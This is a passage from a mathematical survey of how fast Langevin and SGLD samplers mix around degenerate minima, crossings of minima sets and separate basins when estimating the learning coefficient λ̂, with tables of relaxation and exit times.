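In a quadratic direction with curvature a, the average position decays as e^(−nβat/2), so the relaxation time is exactly 2/(nβa). In an exactly flat direction, where only the pull acts, the relaxation time is 2/γ. If the set of minima is curved, Larsson's analysis suggests that only the component of the pull along the set affects the slow motion.

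Delande (2024), in *Sharp spectral gap for degenerated Witten Laplacian*, proves the same scaling in many dimensions. The theorem covers losses with isolated critical points, near which a smooth change of coordinates turns the loss into a sum of pure powers, one for each coordinate. If there is a single minimum and 2k is the highest power at any critical point, every component of the starting distribution decays at a rate of at least order (nβ)^(1/k). A single quartic direction can therefore limit the mixing rate of a whole basin, however many quadratic directions the basin has.

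### From diffusion time to steps

The direction in which the loss has its largest curvature, a_max, limits the step size ε, which is the same in every direction. Setting ε nβ a_max = 0.1 keeps the step-size error in that direction to about 2.5%. For a million examples, with a_max = 1 and γ = 1, this gives ε = 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The last column of the table uses the smaller step of 5 × 10⁻⁸ from the earlier minibatch example.

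| Loss in the direction | Standard deviation under π | Relaxation time | Steps, full gradients | Steps, batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x²/2 | 0.0037 | 0.000028 | 20 | 550 |
| x⁴ | 0.035 | 0.0037 | 2,700 | 74,000 |
| x⁶ | 0.087 | 0.024 | 17,000 | 480,000 |
| Exactly flat | 1 | 2 | 1.4 million | 40 million |

The quartic and sextic rows each omit a constant factor of about 0.7. Each relaxation time reduces a chain's dependence on its starting point by a factor of e, so mixing takes several relaxation times.

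More data widens the gaps between the rows. At this step size, the quadratic count does not depend on nβ, the quartic count grows as √(nβ), and the flat count grows in proportion to nβ. Increasing the dataset from 100,000 to a million examples raises the quartic count from 930 to 2,700 and the flat count from 170,000 to 1.4 million.

The estimator λ̂ does not require full mixing. It depends on the average loss, which is the same on both sides of a symmetric minimum, so a chain that starts at the minimum only has to reach the right spread. This takes half the relaxation time for a quadratic direction and about 30% of it for a quartic one, which is about 600 steps with full gradients for the quartic. Exactly flat directions add no excess loss, so they do not delay λ̂. The longest delays come from directions such as the sextic, which eventually adds 1/6 to λ̂ but almost nothing until the chain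 has spread out.

A stronger pull shortens the longest relaxation time. With γ = 1,000, an exactly flat direction relaxes in about 1,400 steps instead of 1.4 million. But then a quadratic direction with curvature 0.014 contributes only half of what it should to λ̂, and the pull noticeably narrows the distribution in the quartic direction.

### Why the temperature matters

The Poincaré constant ρ summarizes these times in a single number. The slowest component of the starting distribution decays as e^(−ρt/2), so the relaxation time is 2/ρ. *Poincaré Inequality for Local Log-Polyak-Lojasiewicz Measures* (Gong, He and Shen, 2025) compares how ρ changes for different kinds of loss as the temperature 1/(nβ) falls.

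Their diffusion has drift −∇L, without the factor nβ, so one unit of their time equals 2/(nβ) units of diffusion time. This makes steps easy to count. If ε is at the cap of 0.1/(nβ) set by the stiffest direction, as above, each unit of their time takes 20 steps at any temperature.

| Loss | ρ | Time on Gong and colleagues' clock | Diffusion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | of order nβ | constant | of order 1/(nβ) |
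| Connected set of minima, under the conditions below | at least a constant | at most of order nβ | at most a constant |
| Separated minima | exponentially small in nβ | exponential | exponential |

Test functions explain the differences. For a strongly convex loss, the target shrinks towards a point as nβ grows. A function with slope 1 then has a variance of about 1/(nβ), which allows ρ to be large. If the minima form a connected set, a function that varies along the set can keep roughly the same variance and slope as the temperature falls, so ρ cannot keep growing. For example, if a convex loss is zero on an interval of length ℓ and rises outside it, ρ approaches π²/ℓ². With separated minima, ρ becomes very small because the target has almost no mass between them. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells*, prove the exponential growth in mixing time for a class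 of degenerate minima.

An isolated quartic minimum falls between the first two rows. Its ρ is of order √(nβ), so its mixing time, in Gong and colleagues' time units, also grows as √(nβ).

### When the minima form a smooth manifold

Gong and colleagues prove the middle row for a class of non-convex losses. Their central assumption is a local Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. Near each connected set of local minima, there is a constant ν > 0 with

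‖∇L‖² ≥ ν (L − L_min).

The assumptions allow the gradient to vanish at the minima, but not too quickly compared with the excess loss. They also require every critical point away from the minima to be a strict local maximum, which rules out saddles. Far from the minima, the gradient must grow at least in proportion to the distance from them.

In two or more dimensions, these assumptions imply that all the local minima form one connected set S. Gong and colleagues prove that S is a compact, smooth manifold without boundary, such as a circle or a sphere. Their example, the loss ‖x‖³/3 − ‖x‖²/2, has a local maximum at the origin, and its minima form the unit sphere. The minima do not form a convex set, so theorems about convex losses do not apply.

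The mixing time then depends on the shape of S. The Laplace–Beltrami operator is the version of the Laplacian that acts on functions defined on a curved surface. Write μ₁(S) for its smallest nonzero eigenvalue, which is also the Poincaré constant of the uniform distribution on S. On a circle of radius R it equals 1/R², and a particle diffusing around the circle has a relaxation time of 2R². If two large parts of S meet only at a narrow neck, μ₁(S) is small. Gong and colleagues prove that at low enough temperature

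ρ ≥ C μ₁(S),

where C does not depend on the temperature.

The proof has two steps:

1. **Reduce the problem to a thin tube around S.** The tube's radius is proportional to 1/√(nβ). Outside it, the drift towards S is strong enough to overcome the spreading caused by the noise, except near local maxima, where the negative curvature pushes the chain away. A Lyapunov function, exp(nβL/2) with the minimum loss set to zero, makes this precise. Inside the tube nβL varies by at most a constant, so the target density stays within a constant factor of uniform. It is then enough to bound the Poincaré constant of the uniform distribution on the tube.
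2. **Compare the tube with S.** A thin tube is nearly the product of S and a small ball that covers the directions perpendicular to S. The Poincaré constant of a product is the smaller of the two factors' constants. The ball's constant is very large because the ball is small, so S is the bottleneck. The tube's constant equals μ₁(S) up to a relative error proportional to the tube's radius.

The theorem establishes how mixing scales with temperature, but its constant C is too small to give a useful estimate of how many steps a network needs in high dimension. C contains the factor exp(−16 h M/ν²), where h bounds the curvature of the loss near S, M bounds the trace of its Hessian, and ν must also satisfy ‖∇L‖ ≥ ν × (distance to S). If the loss has curvature 1 in 100 directions perpendicular to S, this factor is at most e^(−1,600). By contrast, the true ρ would be close to μ₁(S) at low temperature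 if the curvatures were the same all along S.

In *Metastable diffusions with degenerate drifts*, Assal, Bony and Michel (2022) had already found this scaling in a setting that allows saddles. They consider losses whose critical points form finitely many compact smooth manifolds, with nonzero curvature in every perpendicular direction. They find exactly one exponentially small rate for each manifold of minima, counting the zero rate of the stationary distribution. In diffusion time, all other rates stay above a positive constant. The chain therefore spreads over one manifold in a bounded time and takes exponentially long to move to another. Gong and colleagues add the explicit link to μ₁(S).

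Estimating λ̂ may not require even this bounded time. If the pull is weak and every direction perpendicular to S is curved, each of those directions contributes ½ to λ̂. The estimate is then the same everywhere on S to leading order, so a chain that has explored only a short stretch of S can give the right value.

### Matrix problems with symmetry

Moitra and Risteski (2020), in *Fast Convergence for Langevin Diffusion with Manifold Structure*, study a family of losses whose minima form a manifold. The parameters form a matrix X with r columns, and the loss is the squared error between measurements of XXᵀ and noisy measurements of a true matrix of rank r. The measurements can be all the entries (matrix factorization), a random subset of them (matrix completion), or suitable linear combinations (matrix sensing). Rotating or reflecting the columns of X leaves XXᵀ unchanged, so every minimum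 belongs to a set of equally good ones. This set has two separate pieces, one reached by rotations and the other by reflections.

Their general method divides the neighbourhood of such a set into slices parallel to it, then combines the mixing times within and between slices. The method also requires a bound on how much the distribution within a slice changes from one slice to the next, and a proof that the diffusion stays near the set long enough to mix.

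For the matrix problems, Moitra and Risteski prove that all of these conditions hold. The proof uses the geometry of rotations within a slice and the near-Gaussian shape of the target between slices. If the chain starts within a distance of order 1/√(nβ) of one piece, it converges to the target restricted to the neighbourhood of that piece. The diffusion time does not depend on nβ, but their bound on the number of discrete steps grows in proportion to nβ, as the step count does for an exactly flat direction.

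They put the diffusion time at order 1/(rσ_min²), where σ_min is the smallest singular value of the true X. The dependence on σ_min appears inverted. Doubling all the singular values doubles the size of the set of minima, so Brownian motion takes four times as long to cross it.

The theorem also requires a very low temperature. For factorizing a matrix with 100 rows and rank 5, where all singular values of X equal 1, the required inverse temperature is about 4 × 10¹³, ignoring constants and the accuracy factor. By comparison, the step counts above use an nβ of about 72,000.

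### What these results leave out

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality implies that the loss grows at least quadratically with distance from the minima. The quartic x⁴ violates it because the squared gradient divided by the loss is 16x², which tends to zero at the minimum. For x²y², whose minima are the two coordinate axes, the same ratio is 4(x² + y²). This is positive along each axis except at the origin, where the set of minima also fails to be a manifold. Delande's theorem covers x⁴, whose minimum is isolated, but not x²y², whose minima are not.

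Moitra and Risteski's theorem for matrix problems also stops applying when X has more columns than the true matrix's rank, because the smallest singular value is then zero. An extra column v perpendicular to the true matrix's columns adds vvᵀ to XXᵀ, which adds ‖v‖⁴ to the loss in the factorization problem. The learning coefficient is most informative for over-parameterized models of this kind.

Even smooth minima can fall outside Gong and colleagues' class. If the correct output equals the input in the two-weight linear network from the introduction, the loss is proportional to (xy − 1)², and its minima form the two branches of a hyperbola. Both branches are smooth, but they are unbounded and there is a saddle between them. The Gaussian pull keeps the target from spreading indefinitely along a branch, and γ largely sets the relaxation time.

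Convergence theorems for very wide networks do not establish how long a sampler takes to spread out around a minimum. In *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, Oberweis and Cayci (2025) prove that the expected excess loss decays exponentially towards zero while the parameters stay near their starting values. The noise in their equation vanishes at a minimum, so the process settles there, whereas a chain that samples π keeps an average excess loss of about λ/(nβ).

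### Preconditioning

Preconditioning can reduce the step count by giving each direction its own step size. It multiplies the drift by a matrix P and gives the injected noise covariance εP. If P is the inverse Hessian of U, every direction of a quadratic loss relaxes in about 20 steps, including the exactly flat ones. Bras and Pagès (2021), in *Convergence of Langevin-Simulated Annealing algorithms with multiplicative noise*, note that large models require approximations such as a diagonal P, which helps most when the flat directions line up with individual parameters. The inverse Hessian at w* is also a poor choice of P when the minimum is degenerate. In a quartic direction, the Hessian there contains only the pull γ, so with γ = 1 the step size would be 0.1. ULA would then be unstable beyond |x| = 0.012, although the target's standard deviation is 0.035, and the chain would soon diverge.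 Using the average curvature over the region the chain samples avoids this, and the quartic direction then relaxes in about 30 steps. If P changes with position, the drift needs an additional term involving P's derivatives to keep π stationary. Bras and Pagès's convergence theorem includes this term, but it requires a bounded P and a positive definite Hessian at every global minimum, so it does not cover degenerate minima.

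## What happens where sets of minima cross?

The mixing theorems for smooth sets of minima do not apply where such sets cross, as the two lines of minima of x²y² do. Larsson studies the Langevin diffusion in this case, with the dataset fixed and nβ growing. The analysis covers every non-negative loss that is real-analytic, meaning that near each point it equals its Taylor series. This includes polynomial losses but not the losses of ReLU networks.

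### The drift along a valley

The loss V = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂), where k₁ and k₂ are positive whole numbers, is minimized on the two coordinate axes. Near a point on the x₁-axis other than the origin, V behaves like a constant times x₂^(2k₂), so λ = 1/(2k₂) there. Similarly, λ = 1/(2k₁) on the x₂-axis away from the origin. If k₁ > k₂, the x₂-axis is therefore more degenerate.

Suppose the diffusion starts on the x₁-axis. Larsson gives a heuristic argument for what happens next:

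1. The transverse coordinate x₂ moves fast. Its relaxation time is of order (nβ)^(−1/k₂), so it reaches equilibrium before x₁ has changed much.
2. With x₁ held fixed, the loss is a pure power of x₂. The average of nβV is then exactly 1/(2k₂), whatever the value of x₁.
3. The drift of x₁ is −½nβ ∂V/∂x₁, which equals −(k₁/x₁) nβV. Replacing nβV by its average gives

dx₁ = −(k₁/k₂)/(2x₁) dt + dB.

(One unit of Larsson's time is two units of diffusion time, so the drift in that paper is −(k₁/k₂)/x₁.)

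The valley's width is proportional to |x₁|^(−k₁/k₂), so there is more low-loss space near the origin, and a randomly moving chain tends to drift there. The loss is zero all along the axis, and its average across the valley is the same at every x₁. Differences in loss therefore don't cause the drift, and a plot of the recorded loss would stay level throughout it.

### Reaching the crossing

The equation for x₁ describes a Bessel process. A Bessel process of dimension δ follows

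dR = (δ − 1)/(2R) dt + dB.

*The probability distributions of the first hitting times of Bessel processes* (2011) explains that when δ is a positive whole number, R is the distance between a δ-dimensional Brownian motion and the origin. The definition works for any real δ. Here δ = 1 − k₁/k₂, which is always below 1.

The square of R changes by δ per unit of time on average. If δ is negative, R² therefore falls steadily, and since it cannot go below zero, the process reaches the origin after an average time of r²/|δ|, where r is the starting distance. At δ = 0 there is no average trend in R², but the process still reaches the origin with probability one. (A Bessel process can avoid the origin only if δ is at least 2.)

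*Time-Changed Bessel Processes and Credit Risk* gives the distribution of the arrival time. In this example, the time is r² divided by a chi-squared variable with 1 + k₁/k₂ degrees of freedom. Its median is 0.72r² for x₁²x₂² and 0.42r² for x₁⁴x₂². Without drift, the median would be 2.2r², so the drift shortens the arrival time but does not change how it scales with distance.

What happens at the origin depends on the powers:

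- **If k₁ > k₂**, the process moves onto the x₂-axis and stays there. It now has dimension 1 − k₂/k₁, between 0 and 1, so it returns to the origin repeatedly and passes through it. It does not go back to the x₁-axis, because that valley's share of the volume tends to zero as nβ grows.
- **If k₁ = k₂**, the dimension is zero on both axes and the process stops at the origin.

These statements apply in the limit of infinite nβ. At nβ = 72,382, the averaging argument fails within about 0.06 of the origin for x₁²x₂² and within about 0.15 for x₁⁴x₂², because x₂ no longer relaxes faster than x₁ moves.

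The trap at the origin of x₁²x₂² is also very weak. With a pull of γ = 1 towards the origin, only 11% of the target lies within 0.05 of it in both coordinates, and 24% lies more than 0.5 out along one of the axes. For 90% of the target to lie within 0.1, nβ would have to be about 10⁴⁰. The crossing differs from its arms only in multiplicity, so its advantage in volume grows only logarithmically. A difference in λ has a much larger effect. For x₁⁴x₂² at the same settings, only 3% of the target lies more than 0.5 out along the x₁-axis, and that share falls as (nβ)^(−1/4).

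### The general result

For a general loss, Larsson divides the minima into strata, each containing the points with the same pair (λ, m). One stratum is deeper than another if its λ is smaller, or if their λ values are equal and its m is larger.

The theorem concerns the Dirichlet form, which is the integral of ∇f · ∇g exp(−nβV) for pairs of test functions f and g. This form determines how the diffusion moves. For each stratum, Larsson considers functions that vanish near all deeper strata and whose gradients point along the stratum. For these functions, the integral multiplied by (nβ)^λ (log nβ)^(1−m) converges to a similar integral over the stratum alone, weighted at each point by the low-loss volume around it.

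This limit defines a continuous random process on the stratum. Within the region under study, the process can leave the stratum only by reaching a deeper one. This suggests that the diffusion moves through progressively deeper strata until it reaches the deepest one it can along the connected set of minima. A Gaussian pull adds a drift along the stratum but does not change the strata.

Several parts of this picture remain unproved:

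- Larsson does not prove that the diffusion converges to the limiting processes (weak convergence), or that those processes join into a single one that passes between strata.
- The volume weight should be infinite around every point of a deeper stratum, as it is for the two axes. Larsson expects this but does not prove it. It matters because a process on a D-dimensional stratum, with a weight growing as r^(−p) near a point, has a radial Bessel dimension of D − p. The infinite weight makes this dimension zero or negative, which guarantees that the process arrives.
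- The theorem assumes continuous time and equal noise in all directions. It therefore leaves out finite step sizes and minibatch noise.

The strata are also defined by the training loss, whereas singular learning theory defines λ from the population loss. Noise in the data can remove a crossing. If the labels in the two-weight linear network from the introduction are pure noise with variance 1, then with a million examples the minima of the training loss form a smooth hyperbola, xy = B, with B about ±0.001. But the loss at the origin is only about 1/(2n) above the minimum. The typical excess loss of a sample, of order 1/(nβ), is 28 times larger, so a chain at the standard temperature moves as if the lines still crossed.

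### What a nearby chain measures

The table shows the consequences for an estimate that starts at w* = (0.5, 0), with γ = 1 and nβ = 72,382. The step counts are for the median arrival time and use the two step sizes from the earlier table of relaxation times.

| | x₁²x₂² | x₁⁴x₂² |
|---|---|---|
| λ at w* | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| λ at the crossing | 0.50, with m = 2 | 0.25 |
| Steps to reach the crossing, full gradients | 130,000 | 76,000 |
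| Steps to reach the crossing, batches of 500 | 3.6 million | 2.1 million |
| λ̂ before the chain arrives | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| λ̂ from exact samples of π | 0.43 | 0.24 |

A chain whose diffusion time is short compared with r² gives an estimate for the stratum it started on. With a diffusion time of 0.005, as in Lau and colleagues' smallest networks, a chain on x₁⁴x₂² that starts 0.5 from the crossing has less than a one in ten billion chance of reaching it. To have an even chance, the chain would have to start about 0.11 away.

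Whether this is an error depends on the user's aim. The definition of λ at w* uses a neighbourhood small enough to exclude the crossing, so 0.50 is the correct local value and the exact sampler's estimate is wrong. If the aim is to sample π, or to find the smallest λ in a wider region, 0.50 is an error.

The strict local value is not always useful either. If w* were only 0.01 from the crossing of x₁⁴x₂², its λ would still be 1/2 by definition. But judged by the loss at the scale 1/(nβ), w* would be indistinguishable from a point on the x₂-axis, and exact samples would again give an estimate of about 0.24. Training rarely stops exactly on an isolated crossing, so a definition that ignores nearby deeper strata could miss most such crossings.

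In short chains, the run length determines how far away a stratum can affect the estimate, but users seldom choose it with this in mind. Two runs of different lengths can therefore give correct estimates for different regions. If λ̂ decreases from one checkpoint to the next, the network may only have moved closer to a crossing, with λ at w* unchanged.

Users can set the region with a stronger pull. At γ = 1,000, the target has a standard deviation of about 0.03 along the axis, so the crossing is 16 standard deviations away. The estimate then stays local however long the chain runs, but the stronger pull also reduces the contribution of the curved direction and lowers λ̂ from 0.50 to 0.45.

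### Why ordinary SGD behaves differently

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, had already derived a slow drift along a set of minima from fast motion perpendicular to it. They proved that, as the learning rate η shrinks, SGD near a smooth set of minima converges to a limiting process over a number of steps proportional to 1/η². Their theorem requires the loss to curve upward in every direction perpendicular to the set.

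With equal noise in all directions, the limit is Brownian motion along the set plus a drift of

−¼ ∇ log(product of the nonzero Hessian eigenvalues).

(Their corollary has ½ instead of ¼, but their general theorem gives ¼.) When k₂ = 1, the only nonzero eigenvalue on the x₁-axis is 2x₁^(2k₁), and this drift agrees with Larsson's. The theorem does not cover the crossing, where the eigenvalue is zero, or any part of the axis when k₂ is 2 or more.

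With label noise, the gradient covariance is c times the Hessian for some constant c. SGD then drifts along the set by −(η²c/4) ∇(trace of the Hessian) per step instead of moving randomly. On x₁²x₂² this drift is −η²cx₁, which shrinks to zero at the crossing, while the Langevin drift grows as 1/x₁. SGD therefore approaches the crossing ever more slowly, and in the limiting equation it never arrives. Similarly, in Li and colleagues' main example, a sparse regression, the drift leads towards points where some parameters are zero and the limiting equation is not defined.

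SGLD combines the two drifts. Minibatch noise multiplies the variance across a quadratic valley by 1 + r and, to leading order, the drift along the valley by the same factor. The added drift equals the one Li and colleagues found for label noise. At the minibatch settings used earlier, r is below 1 wherever the valley's curvature is below about 7.6, so the Langevin drift dominates there. That region always includes the neighbourhood of the crossing, where the curvature goes to zero.

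SGD can also stop moving. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* reports simulations on two losses with a line of minima at w₁ = 0 and a more degenerate point at the origin. On (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁², which is quadratic across the line, 1,000 SGD runs moved slowly towards the origin. On (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴, which is quartic across the line, the runs got stuck on the line, because every training example's gradient is zero there.

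The Langevin diffusion would not get stuck on the second loss, because its noise does not depend on the gradients. As on x₁²x₂², it would reach the origin in a median time of about 0.72r². For the second loss, the origin has the same λ as the line, 1/4, and differs only in multiplicity. Even the exact posterior would therefore concentrate there only logarithmically, so the simulation is a weak test of whether SGD finds the regions that the posterior favours.

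### Late training as diffusion in a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026), in *Almost Bayesian*, model the late stage of SGD by analogy with a particle moving through porous rock. The low-loss parameters play the role of the pores, and λ describes how their volume scales. A Brownian particle travels a distance proportional to t^(1/2) in time t, but SGD often slows down more than this late in training. Hennick and De Baerdemacker write the distance as t^(1/d_walk), with

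d_walk = 2λ/d_s.

The volume the process has explored by time t grows as t^(d_s/2), where d_s is the spectral dimension. They argue that d_s cannot exceed λ, and conclude that large low-loss regions trap SGD and slow it down. They predict that if SGD reaches a steady state, its distribution is a tempered posterior, in which the log-likelihood is rescaled according to how accessible each region is.

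This account and Larsson's both imply that a run may not reach the regions that the posterior favours, but they describe the motion differently. In Larsson's limit, the noise has the same strength everywhere and volume affects the motion through the drift, whereas in the porous-medium model degeneracy changes the diffusion coefficient. The derivation of the steady state requires λ to be roughly constant over the region, so it does not apply across a boundary between strata.

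Hennick and De Baerdemacker report that the power law fits well, with R² of at least 0.98 for three small language models and three image classifiers. However, they calculate d_s by multiplying the slope of log distance against log time by 2λ, so any value of λ would fit equally well. Their check that d_s stays below λ only tests whether the slope is below ½. The fitted slopes range from 0.49 for a 33-million-parameter language model, which is almost ordinary Brownian motion, to about 0.001 for the VGG16 image classifier, which hardly moved. The experiments support slow late-stage movement, but the fits do not show that λ causes it.

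The values of λ also came from SGLD, using a single chain of 400 steps of size 10⁻⁵ with γ = 100 and no burn-in. The chain's diffusion time is only 0.004, so the same limits would apply to it near a crossing.

To test the tempered posterior, they trained 500 small networks on a two-dimensional classification problem and compared the solutions with SGLD samples. After tempering, the two distributions over clusters of solutions nearly matched, with a KL divergence of 0.009. But they started the SGLD chains from the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and the lowest λ̂, and chose the model's free length scale to fit the SGD results. If the chains stayed near their starting points, part of the agreement would come from the choice of those points.

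## How long does the chain stay in one basin?

When regions of higher loss separate the basins, the chain settles within one basin quickly and jumps to another only rarely, which is called metastability. The time to leave a basin grows exponentially with the height of the barrier, so a run can be far too short to sample all of π but long enough to sample one basin. To estimate a local learning coefficient, the user usually wants samples from only one basin.

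### The mean exit time

A chain usually leaves a basin over the lowest saddle on its rim. For a non-degenerate minimum and saddle, and a weak pull, the Eyring–Kramers law gives the mean diffusion time to reach the next minimum:

T_exit ≈ 4π/(nβ|a₋|) × √(|det H_saddle| / det H_min) × e^(nβΔL).

- ΔL is the height of the saddle above the minimum. The exponential is the ratio of the target density at the minimum to the density at the saddle.
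- a₋ is the negative curvature at the saddle, in the direction of the exit. On a broad ridge, where a₋ is small, the chain lingers near the top and often turns back.
- H_min and H_saddle are the Hessians of the loss. A wide basin has a small determinant and holds the chain longer. A narrow pass has a large one and is harder to find.

*The Eyring–Kramers law for potentials with nonquadratic saddles* (Berglund and Gentz, 2008) traces the law to work by Eyring in 1935 and Kramers in 1940. The first rigorous proof that holds in any number of dimensions came in 2004.

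The table is calculated for nβ = 72,382 and curvatures of size 1 at the minimum and the saddle, assuming that any other direction has the same curvature at both points. As before, the step sizes are 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ with full gradients and 5 × 10⁻⁸ with batches of 500.

| Barrier ΔL | e^(nβΔL) | Mean exit time | Steps, full gradients | Steps, batches of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | 37 | 0.0065 | 4,700 | 130,000 |
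| 0.0001 | 1,400 | 0.24 | 175,000 | 4.8 million |
| 0.0002 | 1.9 million | 340 | 240 million | 6.7 billion |
| 0.001 | e^72 | 5 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10³³ | 9 × 10³⁴ |

The formula assumes that nβΔL is large, so it is only rough in the first row. Doubling the barrier from 0.0001 to 0.0002 lengthens the stay 1,400-fold, so only a narrow range of barrier heights gives a stay about as long as a given run.

The Hessian determinants can affect the exit time as much as the barrier height does. If the loss is twice as curved at the saddle as at the minimum in each of 100 directions, the exit time grows by a factor of 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵. Raising the barrier by 0.0005 would have a similar effect.

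The sampler's Gaussian pull also lengthens the exit time. It adds about γr²/2 to the exponent, where r is the distance from w* to the saddle. With γ = 100, this multiplies the exit time by 270,000 at r = 0.5 but has almost no effect at r = 0.02. Minibatch noise shortens the exit time. If it raised the effective temperature by 13% all the way to the saddle, the chain would cross a barrier of 0.0001 about 2.3 times sooner and one of 0.001 about 4,000 times sooner.

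### Degenerate minima and saddles

If one of the curvatures is zero, the Eyring–Kramers formula gives an exit time of zero or infinity. Berglund and Gentz derive the correct prefactor by replacing curvatures with integrals. In diffusion time, their result becomes

T_exit ≈ 2 × (Mℓ/S) × e^(nβΔL).

M is the integral of exp(−nβ(L − L_min)) over the basin. ℓ measures the length of the top of the pass along the exit direction. It is the integral of exp(−nβu) along that direction, where u is the drop in loss below the saddle. S measures the width of the pass. It is the same integral taken over the directions across the pass, with u replaced by the rise in loss above the saddle.

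Replacing a quadratic of curvature 1 with a quartic of coefficient 1 changes one of these integrals by a factor of about 0.72(nβ)^(1/4), which is 12 at nβ = 72,382. The effect depends on where the quartic direction is:

- Along the exit direction at the saddle, it lengthens the stay 12-fold.
- Across the pass, it shortens the stay 12-fold.
- At the minimum, it lengthens the stay 12-fold.

Berglund and Gentz prove the two saddle cases and remark that flat minima are straightforward, because only M changes.

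M is the integral Z(nβ) from the introduction, which scales as (nβ)^(−λ) (log nβ)^(m−1), so the learning coefficient λ helps determine the exit time. If the saddle stays the same, lowering λ by 1 lengthens the exit time by a factor of order nβ. This increase disappears if the same directions are equally flat at the saddle.

Avelin, Julin and Viitasaari (2022), in *Geometric Characterization of the Eyring-Kramers Formula*, allow minima and saddles that are flatter than any polynomial. They bound the mean time to reach a lower minimum by a constant times

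V(1/(nβ)) × (length of the ridge top)/(cross-section of the pass) × e^(nβΔL),

plus a small additive error. V is the same volume function that defines λ, and the length and cross-section are those of the region within 1/(nβ) of the saddle's loss.

Several saddles of equal height combine like capacitors. Compared with a single saddle, two equal saddles in parallel halve the exit time, and two in series double it.

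This result is an upper bound with an unspecified constant, so it can't guarantee that a chain stays in one basin. It also requires the loss near each minimum to be close to a convex function, which excludes x²y², whose low-loss region is a cross. Near such a crossing, the chain can reach a more degenerate stratum without climbing a barrier.

### Guarantees for sampling every basin

Most theorems about SGLD on non-convex losses concern the search for a global minimum, so the chain must be able to move between basins. Raginsky, Rakhlin and Telgarsky (2017), in *Non-Convex Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proved the first guarantee of this kind for a finite number of steps. They assume that the gradient is Lipschitz, which excludes the polynomial losses discussed earlier, and that the loss is dissipative, meaning that the gradient pulls the chain inward when it is far from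 the origin.

Their proof has three steps:

1. SGLD stays close to the Langevin diffusion, with a Wasserstein error that grows only in proportion to the diffusion time. Earlier bounds grew exponentially.
2. A log-Sobolev inequality makes the diffusion converge to π.
3. At low temperature, a draw from π has nearly the lowest possible loss.

One can therefore first choose a long enough diffusion time, then a small enough step size and large enough batches to keep the error of the first step low.

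The difficulty is the Poincaré constant ρ. Raginsky and colleagues' general estimate allows 1/ρ to be as large as e^(Õ(nβ+d)), where Õ omits logarithmic factors. They call this estimate very conservative, but note that exponential dependence on nβ is unavoidable when there are several minima. For optimization they suggest an inverse temperature of order log n, which is about 14 for a million examples. At that temperature, barriers well below 0.07 hardly matter. The standard estimator of λ uses an inverse temperature about 5,000 times higher.

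Later work reduced the computation required. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Global Convergence of Langevin Dynamics Based Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization*, analysed the discrete chain directly instead of comparing it with the diffusion. Chen, Sekhari and Sridharan (2024), in *Langevin Dynamics*, bounded the time to reach a near-optimal loss without proving that the chain mixes. The table omits constants and logarithms, and τ is the allowed error.

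| Source | Guarantee | Cost | Mixing constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raginsky and colleagues | Average loss within τ of its level near equilibrium | d⁹/(ρ⁵τ⁸) gradients | ρ, Poincaré |
| Xu and colleagues | The same | d⁷/(g⁵τ⁵) gradients | g, spectral gap of the discrete chain |
| Zou and colleagues | Total variation distance to π of at most τ | d⁴(nβ)²/(c⁴τ²) gradients | c, Cheeger |
| Chen, Sekhari and Sridharan | Reaches a loss within τ of the global minimum | the larger of d³/ρ³ and d²/(ρ²τ²) gradients | ρ, Poincaré |
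| Naldi and colleagues | Average loss within τ of the global minimum | (nβ)²d/(α²τ²) steps with full gradients | α, log-Sobolev |

The Cheeger constant α is the smallest ratio of surface to probability mass over all regions that hold at most half of the mass. Like the other constants, it can be exponentially small, and Naldi and colleagues note that going from 1/α³ to 1/α² then removes an exponential factor. But no row gives a feasible number of steps when the barriers are many times higher than 1/(nβ).

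### Reaching a basin and staying there

In *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2017) bound the time the chain takes to first enter a chosen set U, such as the set of approximate local minima. They use a restricted Cheeger constant, which takes the ratio of surface to mass only over regions outside U. A bottleneck between two good basins therefore doesn't lower the constant, because both basins lie in U. For a version of SGLD confined to a bounded region, the number of steps needed to reach U is at most a polynomial divided by the fourth power of this constant. Under suitable conditions, the constant is large enough for the chain to reach an approximate local minimum in polynomial time.

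Changing nβL by at most ν everywhere changes the restricted Cheeger constant by a factor of at most e^(2ν). Dips in the loss shallower than about 1/(nβ) (0.000014 at nβ = 72,382) therefore do not trap the chain for long. The estimator λ̂ is also insensitive to detail below this scale.

In *On Stationary-Point Hitting Time and Ergodicity of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, Chen, Du and Tong (2019) obtained tighter bounds with a more direct proof. In some cases, the time to reach a point with a small gradient does not depend on the dimension.

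A chain that estimates λ starts at a trained network, so it matters how long it stays in that basin. Tzen, Liang and Raginsky (2018), in *Local Optimality and Generalization Guarantees for the Langevin Algorithm via Empirical Metastability*, study ULA around one non-degenerate minimum. They prove that, with high probability, the chain either strays from a shrinking neighbourhood of the minimum within a short recurrence time, or is close to the minimum by then and remains there for a long time. The recurrence time depends on the smallest curvature and not on the dimension, and it is zero if the chain starts close enough to the minimum.

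The proof approximates the gradient as linear near the minimum, which turns the diffusion into a Gaussian process plus a small remainder. It then bounds the chance of a large excursion in each short interval and adds up these bounds.

The guarantee is much weaker than the Eyring–Kramers law. If ΔL is the excess loss at the edge of the neighbourhood, the constants in the proof give a stay of roughly exp(nβΔL/21 − d) for the continuous process. With ΔL = 0.001 and nβ = 72,382, the first term is 3.4, so the theorem gives no useful bound beyond a few dimensions. For ULA, the allowed step size also shrinks in proportion to the length of the stay. The theorem does not cover minibatches. At a degenerate minimum, the smallest curvature is zero, so the recurrence time is infinite.

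### What a Fisher-information guarantee certifies

Balasubramanian and colleagues, in *Towards a Theory of Non-Log-Concave Sampling* (2022), avoid exponential constants by measuring the error differently. The relative Fisher information of a distribution μ with respect to π is

FI(μ‖π) = E_μ ‖∇ log(μ/π)‖².

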